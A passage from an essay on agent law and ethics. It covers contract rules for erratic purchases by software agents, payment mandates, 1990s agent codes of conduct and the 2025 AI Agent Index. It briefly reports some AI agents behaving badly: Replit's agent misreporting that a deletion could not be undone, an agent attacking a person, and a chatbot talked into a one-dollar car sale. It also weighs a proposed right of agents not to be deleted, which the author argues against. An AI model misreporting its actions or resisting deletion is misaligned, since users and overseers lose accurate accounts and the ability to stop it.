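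Chopra and White have the better argument for ordinary purchases, because sending an agent out to shop is itself conduct on which a seller can reasonably rely. For erratic purchases, they show that the choice of theory decides who bears the loss:

| Theory | If the program makes an erratic deal |
|---|---|
| Tool | The user must honour it, but may be able to recover the loss from the designer |
| Reasonable appearance of agreement | The user need not honour it if the other side could not reasonably have thought the user would agree |
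| Legal agent | The user need not honour it if it was outside the program's actual and apparent authority |
| Legal person | The same, but the other side can also sue the program |

### What American lawmakers chose

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model legislation for the American states, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in July 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed, expressly or by their behaviour, to do business electronically.

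Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. The official comment explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A deal is therefore not invalid merely because no person thought about it, but ordinary contract law still determines its terms and whether it has some other defect.

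The drafters chose the tool theory. In their comment on the definition of "electronic agent", they call the program a tool with no will of its own and generally hold whoever employs it responsible for the results. But they also quoted Allen and Widdison's description of computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions. They wrote that courts could interpret the definition accordingly if such programs appeared while the Act was in force.

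### A hundred cartridges instead of ten

Suppose Dana wants ten printer cartridges at $30 each, but the shop receives an order for a hundred. The bill is $3,000 instead of the $300 she expected. Under Section 10 of the Act, the result depends on who made the mistake and whether anyone had a chance to catch it.

Dana can cancel if she typed the extra zero herself on the shop's automated website and the site gave her no chance to correct it. She has to tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the cartridges, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but the right doesn't apply if the site displays the order and asks her to confirm it.

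If Dana asked for ten and her own agent changed the number to a hundred, she doesn't have that right, because the right covers only mistakes made by an individual. She may still be able to get out of the contract if she and the shop had agreed on a check, for instance that the shop would send the quantity back and her agent would compare it with her request. If one side skips the check and the check would have revealed the error, that side bears the risk.

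| Who made the mistake | Opportunity to catch it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, on the shop's site | None | Dana can cancel if she meets the conditions |
| Dana, on the shop's site | A confirmation screen | The general law of mistake applies |
| Dana's agent | An agreed check, which the shop skipped | Dana can cancel |
| Dana's agent | An agreed check, which her agent skipped | The shop can cancel, but section 10 gives Dana no such right |
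| Dana's agent | No agreed check | The general law of mistake applies |

These rules have a gap that matters more now than in 1999. Suppose Dana accidentally types "100" into her own shopping assistant, and the assistant faithfully passes the order on. A person made the mistake, but section 10 protects people who make mistakes when dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. On the most natural reading, Dana loses that protection by delegating the purchase. A confirmation screen may not help her either if the assistant clicks "confirm".

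Under the general law of mistake, Dana's chances are much better if the shop had reason to know that something was wrong. A hundred cartridges would be an odd order for a household that usually buys two, but an ordinary one for a large office. When both sides use programs, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and upheld the trades because he had not known that the other side would be making a mistake. They relied on the fact that these programs always produced the same output from the same input. Their reasoning is hard to apply to Dana's case, because a language model may produce different outputs from the same input, and its developer knows nothing about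 Dana or her cartridges.

### UNCITRAL and the unexpected deal

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) returned to the problem for newer technology. One of its working papers describes the worry that people may be unable to explain what an AI system did or to trace its output to what any particular party wanted. In July 2024, the commission adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which covers AI and deals between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

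Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. If they haven't, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that nobody can avoid this merely because "the outcome was unexpected". Dana therefore could not disown the order just by showing that she hadn't expected what her agent did.

Article 8 softens the result. Broadly, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This is close to Chopra and White's reasonable appearance of agreement, and it gives courts the flexibility that Allen and Widdison found missing from the tool theory. It would also give a sensible result in the case of the customer who, in December 2023, talked a California car dealer's chatbot into "selling" him a new Chevrolet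 for one dollar, since he could hardly have believed that the dealer wanted to sell at that price.

These rules mainly protect users whose agents do something obviously absurd. An agent that pays 20% too much, or buys the wrong model, gives the shop no reason to suspect a mistake. Consumers may need more protection. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their own contracts, though the institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

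### Signed mandates

Payment companies are trying to address the problem by recording what the user authorised before the agent buys anything. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with more than 60 partners. The protocol relies on "mandates", digital records that a user signs with a cryptographic key.

The first version of the protocol distinguished two situations. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop confirms its contents and price, and the user signs that exact basket. Dana would see "100 cartridges, $3,000" before she committed. If the user will be away, for example because concert tickets go on sale at night, she signs an instruction in advance. The instruction can name the permitted shops and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date. It also includes a plain-language description of what she wants, which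 the agent writes and she confirms. The agent can then buy without asking her again.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced a different safeguard the same month. The shop receives a payment token that works only for that shop and only up to a set amount. Like a Telescript permit, the token limits the damage without anyone having to establish what the user meant.

A signed mandate could make Kerr's approach much easier to apply. It is good evidence of the agent's actual authority, and a shop that can read it can't reasonably believe that the agent may do more than it allows. If Dana's mandate sets a $400 limit, software can reject the $3,000 order at once, without a lawyer's help. But a mandate can also be used against the person who signed it. If Dana signed a hurried or badly worded instruction, the shop has better proof of her consent than it would without the mandate, and the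 evidence on approval prompts suggests that many people will sign without reading carefully.

### What if the instruction was vague?

Most of these rules assume that somebody can compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. That was easy in Kasbah, where the user had entered numbers. Suppose Dana tells an LLM agent, "We're nearly out of cartridges, so get enough to last, and don't go over $4,000." The agent finds a discount on large orders and buys a hundred. Nobody mistyped anything, and no number changed on the way to the shop. It is unclear whether the agent made an error, because Dana asked for enough to last and a hundred cartridges will certainly do that.

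Dana would have to pay, and section 10 would be of little use to her. Section 14 recognises the contract, and under article 8 the shop could say that it saw a valid order within a signed limit. Agency law would probably give the same result, because Dana has given the agent a budget and let the shop see it.

That is fair between Dana and the shop, because she chose the agent and the wording, and the shop could not have known that she meant ten. The rules therefore fit LLM agents as far as the seller is concerned. They help much less in deciding whether the company that supplied the agent should compensate users when the agent misinterprets a reasonable request, a question that will trouble users more often. The Act and the Model Law deal with the two parties to the sale, and the agent's supplier is usually not one of them.

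For many purchases, the practical remedy is to return the goods. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and many shops elsewhere accept returns voluntarily. Dana could then keep ten cartridges and return the rest, if the shop allows partial returns and she hasn't opened the boxes. However, the European right does not cover tickets for a concert on a particular date, and a used car from a private seller may come with no right of return. A mandate can cap the price of that car, but no payment system can check whether it is "reliable", so the user should see the car, or at least the final offer, before the agent accepts it.

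## What codes of conduct were proposed, and what became of them?

Contract law can settle what Dana owes for a hundred cartridges, but it offers little guidance on how to build an agent or run one considerately. Several people in the 1990s tried to write rules for that. Koster's guidelines, Eichmann's duties for web agents and the softbot rules reached the widest audience, partly because Nwana copied some of them into his survey. Other attempts between 1994 and 2000 are much less known, and none of them were generally accepted.

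### Electronic personas

In November 1994 Carol J. Orwant published "EPER ethics", a four-page paper, in the proceedings of a computer ethics conference in Tennessee (dblp, *Ethics in Computer Age 1994*, 1994). An eper, or electronic persona, was an intelligent agent with a social role, such as a business representative, a teacher or a civil servant.

Orwant proposed that an eper answer to its originator, and that the originator answer to the online communities in which the eper took part. The eper would have to carry out tasks as directed, keep information intact and report accurately on its progress. Replit's coding agent would have broken the last of these rules when it wrongly told its user that he could not undo the deletion of his database.

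The two steps make sense because a community can't get an apology or compensation from a program. But the second step works only if people can find the originator, which Scott Shambaugh could not do when an agent attacked him.

Epers also had rights, including privacy, autonomy and anonymity. They could refuse to give any information beyond "key identifiers", and people were not supposed to delete them arbitrarily. Letting them withhold other information is reasonable if the identifiers lead back to a responsible person when something goes wrong. Protection from deletion is harder to defend, because somebody has to be able to stop a harmful program immediately, without first arguing over whether the decision is arbitrary.

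### Making users pay for their agents

By 1997 people who had never written a robot could run one. David Wallace Croft, an engineer at Analytic Services, thought this changed who needed to behave well. *Internet Agent Etiquette* (Croft, 1997) repeated the usual advice to obey robots.txt, pause between requests and remember which pages the agent had visited, and added two demands concerning users.

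First, developers should identify and authorise people before letting them use an agent, so they could cut off anyone who abused it. Koster had asked robot writers to supply their own e-mail address, but that was less useful once the writer and the user were different people. Second, users should pay the true cost of the bandwidth and computing their agents consumed, which Croft expected would make users much more economical.

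Suppose a user tells an agent to check the price of a printer at 40 shops every ten minutes, which takes 5,760 requests a day. If each request cost, say, a tenth of a cent, the user would pay $5.76 a day, and the total would soon exceed any likely saving on the printer. Checking twice a day would take 80 requests and cost eight cents. Without a charge, the user has no reason to check less often.

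Croft did not say who would receive the money. If the agent's operator keeps the money, the user becomes more careful, but the shops still pay for their own servers. A charge also does little to restrain a company that earns far more from the information than it pays for the requests.

Croft thought developers had a moral duty too, because a developer "will often know of but not bear the cost of sub-optimal design". He admitted that delays, access checks and accounting would make an agent less effective, and hoped that cleverer programming would make up for it. Accepting a less effective agent was a lot to ask of a company with competitors. Croft quoted the journalist Andrew Leonard, who had written that year that the fastest robot ensured the best search engine.

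Something like Croft's charge now exists, though for a different reason. Many users of LLM agents pay by how much they use the model, so they have a reason to avoid pointless work. The money goes to the model provider, and the websites the agents read get nothing unless they charge for access, for instance through TollBit.

### A workshop in Dublin

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, had a better chance than any individual of getting a code adopted. This association of companies and universities wrote specifications so that agents from different makers could work together. Its organiser, the Italian engineer Leonardo Chiariglione, attracted 25 organisations to a first meeting in April 1996 and 50 to a second in June.

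On 15 July 1998 FIPA held a one-day workshop in Dublin on agents and ethics. *The Impact of Agents on Communications and Ethics* (Chiariglione, 1998) gives the programme. Of the six invited speakers, four worked in journalism or media ethics, one, Tara Kalagher Giunta, was a lawyer, and one, Abe Mamdani, was an engineer. Mamdani promised to raise questions but not to answer them.

Giunta asked whether a user could legally give an agent the authority to make contracts, and how to prevent misuse of the information agents collect. John Pavlik, who ran a centre for new media at Columbia University, considered privacy the main ethical concern about agents that select and summarise the news. Abraham Santibañez, a Chilean journalist, described a cable television company that was changing foreign programmes, mostly by cutting them, to suit its own values. Its defenders argued that viewers were not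 prepared for crime, violence and sex. An agent that filters the news could make similar cuts without its user ever knowing.

The last session was a 90-minute panel about a fictional engineer, Stan McGregor, who has combined several kinds of software into "choreographed intelligent agents" that meet people's needs over the Internet. When a client tells his computer that he is lonely, it displays within a minute a long list of remedies, including the telephone numbers of friends and relatives, escort services and psychologists who take calls on the air. The sentence in the programme that introduces a serious list of ethical issues facing Stan ends at "such as", so the list itself is missing.

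Some problems are easy to think of. Somebody has to decide whether the client's sister or an escort service comes first, and an escort service might pay to be first. Stan's company would also have a record of who was lonely and when. Croft's etiquette would have allowed this agent, which does exactly what the client asked and overloads nobody's server, but it might still harm him. That makes it a better test for a code of conduct than a runaway robot.

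### What FIPA did with the workshop's questions

The workshop had almost no visible effect on FIPA's specifications. Two days later, *FIPA 98 specification* (Chiariglione, 1998) listed the seven parts that FIPA was developing that year: agent management, interaction between people and agents, manufacturing, security, mobility, a service for shared vocabularies and a guide for developers. FIPA had produced these drafts before the workshop, but it was accepting comments until 12 October, so there was still time to add something. The 1998 specifications in FIPA's catalogue (FIPA, 2001) include none on ethics, privacy or liability. Titles are weak evidence of what a long technical document contains, but a code of conduct would probably have had its own title.

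FIPA's work on security came closest to the workshop's concerns, but it did not last either. The *Agent Security Management Specification* (1998) was obsolete by August 2000, and the catalogue lists no successor.

From the beginning, FIPA left such matters to system builders. Under the principles Chiariglione set out in 1996 in *Helping agent technologies get across to the market place*, FIPA would specify how components behaved towards each other, but not how they worked internally. Whoever assembled the components into a system had to make sure that it was fit for its purpose and legal.

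This division of labour is normal for a standards body, which would not usually decide questions such as which telephone numbers a lonely man should see. But it meant that the organisation with the most influence over how agents communicated took no position on what they should do, and left that question to companies that might never have heard of the workshop.

### A league of agent builders

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had worked on a humanoid robot at MIT, wanted the people who built agents to organise themselves. Her paper, *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)* (Bryson, 2000), focused on agents that resemble people. She thought companies could make money by exploiting their customers' social instincts. She argued that people have limited time and devotion, so whatever they give to a machine that doesn't need it is lost to people and animals that do.

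Bryson's concern began with the MIT robot Cog. In its first year it was a collection of aluminium and motors that did not work, but many visitors, including doctoral students from Harvard and MIT, told her unprompted that it would be unethical to unplug it. She acknowledged that these were anecdotes, not data.

Members of the league would make three promises to their customers:

- **Honesty.** They would not persuade anyone that an agent's needs mattered as much as those of people or animals. Each product would carry a notice that its apparent joy or suffering was the work of a programmer. In products for children, the characters themselves would explain this.
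- **Serenity.** An agent that learned or developed would come with a way to save its state, so that a crash or a power cut would not destroy something its user had grown attached to.
- **Selflessness.** Nobody would build an agent that could suffer, had political ambitions or had good reason to fear its own death. If an agent became culturally valuable, its makers would ensure that someone could recreate it, so that saving it never competed with saving a life.

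Bryson and Orwant both wanted to protect agents from deletion, but for nearly opposite reasons. Orwant treated this protection as the eper's right. Bryson wanted a backup for the user's sake, and thought it wrong to build anything that would need such a right for itself. Her position is easier to put into practice, because a developer can add a save function without deciding whether a program has interests. But it offers less protection now that companies run most chatbots on their own servers, because a user who has saved every conversation can still lose the character when the company replaces the model.

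Bryson modelled the league on magicians' societies, which teach their members ethical standards and inform the public about the deceptive power of magic. The societies cannot stop faith healers, but they help people recognise them. The league would have low dues, a website and perhaps T-shirts reading "You Have a Right to Autosave". One reviewer thought the idea was a joke, and Bryson conceded that it was hard to be entirely serious about something so obviously fun. Not every developer had to join, because she expected that if enough of them followed the code, the public would learn what to demand from the rest.

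Expulsion from a magicians' society matters because the member loses access to its secrets. But Bryson accepted that AI was partly a science and should have fewer secrets, which left the league with little to withhold from a company that broke its promises.

Five years later the field still had no generally accepted code. In *Software Agents: Ethical Issues Concerning Agent Autonomy*, Bignell (2005) complained that neither developers nor governing bodies had dealt adequately with the social consequences of agents. He proposed another code and warned that spyware was making people suspicious of agents in general.

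### Why robots.txt spread

Koster's robots.txt file is the exception. It differed from the other proposals in what it cost, who benefited and how easily people could notice a breach:

| Proposal | Cost to the agent's maker | Who benefited | Could an outsider see a breach? | Who could apply pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One extra request per site and a simple check | Administrators and robot writers | Yes, in the server's log | Administrators and other robot writers |
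| Orwant's epers | Accurate reports and a traceable originator | Users and online communities | Sometimes | The community, if it could find the originator |
| Croft's etiquette | User accounts, billing and a slower agent | Mainly the websites visited | Excessive speed, yes; missing user records, no | Administrators, but only over speed |
| Bryson's league | A notice and a save function | Customers | Yes, if the notice was missing | The league, over its own members |

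The most important difference between robots.txt and the other codes may be that robots.txt also benefited the developers who obeyed it. It steered their robots away from endless generated pages that would have wasted the robots' time. The other codes gave developers little in return for their trouble except a good reputation.

Koster's fame alone doesn't seem to explain why robots.txt was adopted and Orwant's proposal wasn't. Koster kept the public list of robots and had the attention of nearly everyone who wrote one, while Orwant had four pages in a volume of conference proceedings. But Koster's own guidelines had the same readers as robots.txt, and they never became a formal standard. Most of them concerned things outsiders couldn't check, such as whether the operator had tested the robot at home first or stayed logged in while it ran. Robots.txt could be read by a program, and a site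 administrator could check the log to see whether a robot had obeyed it.

This explanation doesn't account for speed. The 2022 standard leaves it out, even though an administrator can see from the log how fast a robot is making requests, and speed caused many of the original complaints. Perhaps a limit was harder to agree on, since a pace that crashed one server might be trivial for another.

The spread of the file is also weaker evidence of obedience than it seems. Robot operators had little reason to break the rules as long as they and website owners wanted roughly the same thing. Once publishers started using the file to keep their text from AI companies, obeying it meant giving up pages the companies wanted, and TollBit began counting large numbers of requests for forbidden addresses.

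### How the first wave of agents ended

Interest in general-purpose agents faded before most of the proposed codes had anything to regulate. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007), James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute observed that there had been much research and talk but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007) that agent technologies were everywhere. Both could be right, because a company can use a technique from agent research in software that its customers wouldn't call an agent.

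According to Greenwood (2004), in *FIPA The Foundation for Intelligent, Physical Agents*, FIPA's specifications became standards in 2002, and the organisation had 60 members at its peak. But the specifications suited the Web badly. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) attributes this to their complexity and a mismatch with the Web's design. A web server can answer each request independently, without keeping a record of earlier ones. FIPA's agents held structured conversations and relied on directories and management services, which was more than a programmer needed for a simple task such as looking up the price of a flight.

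Virginia and Frank Dignum, who had each worked in the field for over 25 years, wrote more bluntly in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (2020) that agents had failed to deliver in electronic commerce, web services, games and social simulation. They gave two main reasons. First, people outside the field had no agent platform that was easy to use, whereas anyone could download a neural network and start working with it. Second, the theories left out essential parts of the problems. For example, developers could use them to give a video game character goals and plans, but not to work out how to move its body.

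This history also helps explain why there was so little demand for a code of conduct. Poslad noted in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* that most designs had led to systems in which a single developer built all the agents. That developer could program them to cooperate. Rules of conduct become necessary when agents from different developers interact, which seldom happened except among web robots.

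Different groups continued different parts of the earlier work. Search companies and administrators maintained robots.txt, and lawyers kept studying electronic contracts. Researchers on multi-agent systems, meaning groups of agents that cooperate or compete, kept working on negotiation, trust and social rules. In 2002 they merged three meetings into one annual conference, AAMAS, which still exists.

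### Are today's developers reinventing old work?

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for what his field has called intelligent agents since the 1990s, and that people who don't know this will repeat old mistakes. He grants that language models add something important, because they can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, while older agents could choose only from a fixed library of plans.

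La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed complaint in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. Michael Wooldridge, a co-author, helped define the field in the 1990s. They write that the agent frameworks of large companies draw on machine-learning research and cite nothing else. They also looked for papers on LLM agents that work asynchronously, each at its own pace. Researchers have studied the problems this raises for decades, such as whether new data should wait when one agent sends it while another is still processing the last batch. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that dealt with such problems, while a public list of papers on LLM agents had more than 1,400 entries.

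That is good evidence of neglect but doesn't show that the neglect does harm. La Malfa and colleagues fairly set out the case against their own position. In most commercial systems a central program hands out the tasks, and this may be all they need. Few practical jobs involve an open environment full of strangers' agents, and better models may overcome some of the present weaknesses. These objections are convincing for a team of coding agents inside one company, but less so for a shopping agent that has to bargain with a shop's agent.

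Formal languages for communication between agents are the clearest example of what developers have set aside. Each message in KQML and its successor, FIPA's Agent Communication Language, carried a label for what the sender was doing, such as informing, requesting or proposing. The idea came from speech act theory in philosophy, which treats utterances as actions. LLM agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language.

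*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Someone wants to avoid a visitor to their university, so their agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent is supposed to answer only if it already has the information. An LLM agent, trying to be helpful, might ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know. The older languages had separate types of request for asking what an agent already knew and asking it to find out.

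A label would help, but it wouldn't be enough. The user could already write "don't ask the visitor" in English, and a model that doesn't follow that sentence might not follow the label either. The label becomes much more useful if it works like a permission, with a program outside the model reading it and blocking outgoing messages while the agent answers that kind of question.

Some current work does use the older research. *Coral Protocol* (2025), which describes infrastructure for connecting agents, discusses both KQML and FIPA's language and concludes that neither achieved wide adoption among LLM agents. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the categories of speech act theory to describe what LLM agents wrote while playing the game Among Us. Philosophers devised these categories to describe human speech, and the designers of KQML and FIPA's language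 later used them to prescribe how agents should write to each other.

Multi-agent researchers are partly responsible for the gap, and some of them admit it. Dignum and Dignum write that their community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". The older research was also incomplete. In 2020 they wrote that research on how an agent could join an open system built by strangers had never got further than proofs of concept. Today's agents most need help in that situation, and the older literature offers developers some good ideas about it but no finished solution.

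Wooldridge sounded more hopeful in his May 2026 AAMAS keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, where he said that language models had "given new life to our old dream" (Wooldridge, 2026). He described DeepMind's co-Scientist, in which several agents work on a research problem much as a team of experts would, as having exactly the structure that his field had imagined decades earlier.

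This argument is mainly about architecture and protocols, but it touches on conduct when Dignum and Dignum complain that LLM agents lack explicit norms and roles. Naming a safety lead helped in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, which suggests that roles, at least, are worth having.

Robots.txt is the only one of these codes of conduct that was clearly carried forward, since Koster helped write both the original and the 2022 standard. Similarities between the other codes and later practice are weak evidence of influence, because anyone who receives complaints about an agent will soon think of giving it a name and keeping a log, even without having read Croft.

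### The old duties in current products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether today's agents meet such duties. It collects 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. The agents include chat assistants such as ChatGPT Agent, browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and tools that businesses use to build their own agents. The index is based on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and includes no tests of how the agents behaved.

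This table sets their findings beside the duties that came up repeatedly in the 1990s:

| Duty | Version from the 1990s | The 30 agents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name and an e-mail address with each request (Koster) | 7 publish stable names and network addresses; 6 use names like an ordinary Chrome browser's; 1 signs its requests |
| Moderation | A pause between requests (Koster, Croft) | No figure |
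| Respect for refusals | Obeying robots.txt (Koster, Eichmann, Croft) | 6 have a statement that their crawlers obey it |
| Vigilance | Preventing unintended harm from a user's request (Eichmann, Weld and Etzioni) | 8 limit what the agent's tools may do; 9 have no documented safeguards |
| Logging | A record of what the robot did (Koster) | 10 provide detailed records of actions; 12 offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when users reach a limit |
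| User accountability | Identified users who pay for what they consume (Croft) | No figure |

The numbers are based on what companies have documented, so an agent's actual behavior may be better or worse. Staufer and colleagues write, for example, that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that 21 of the 30 have no documented default. Some of the figures are also out of date. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests at the time, but Meta has since begun signing some of Muse's requests.

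Still, the results are poor for duties that have been familiar for 30 years. Sixteen of the agents have no clear statement of how they treat websites, including whether they obey robots.txt or how they handle tests meant to keep programs out. Some agents imitate people, as Eichmann expected. The company Browser Use, for example, advertises an agent that browses "like a human".

Koster's logs helped an operator answer a stranger's complaint, whereas current products keep records mainly for the customer. A website owner who wants to know why an agent submitted the same form 40 times usually can't see those records.

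Companies that sell tools for building agents tend to divide responsibility as FIPA did in 1996. They generally leave it to customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and seven of the 13 tools offer safeguards that the customer can set up. This is defensible when the customer is a large bank with its own engineers, but a small shop may not know that it has taken on the responsibility.

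Publicity puts some pressure on companies, but apparently not much. Staufer and colleagues gave them four weeks to correct the entries about their products, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Information was missing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers could fill in all eight of these entries only for Claude Code.

Croft's demand that users be identifiable has come closer to being met than the table shows, mostly because companies need to bill their customers. Anyone who subscribes to a commercial agent has an account and usually a payment card on file, so the provider can find and exclude an abusive customer. But the people who run a website the agent visits can see only the provider's traffic, and someone who spreads an agent's work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, can still escape notice.
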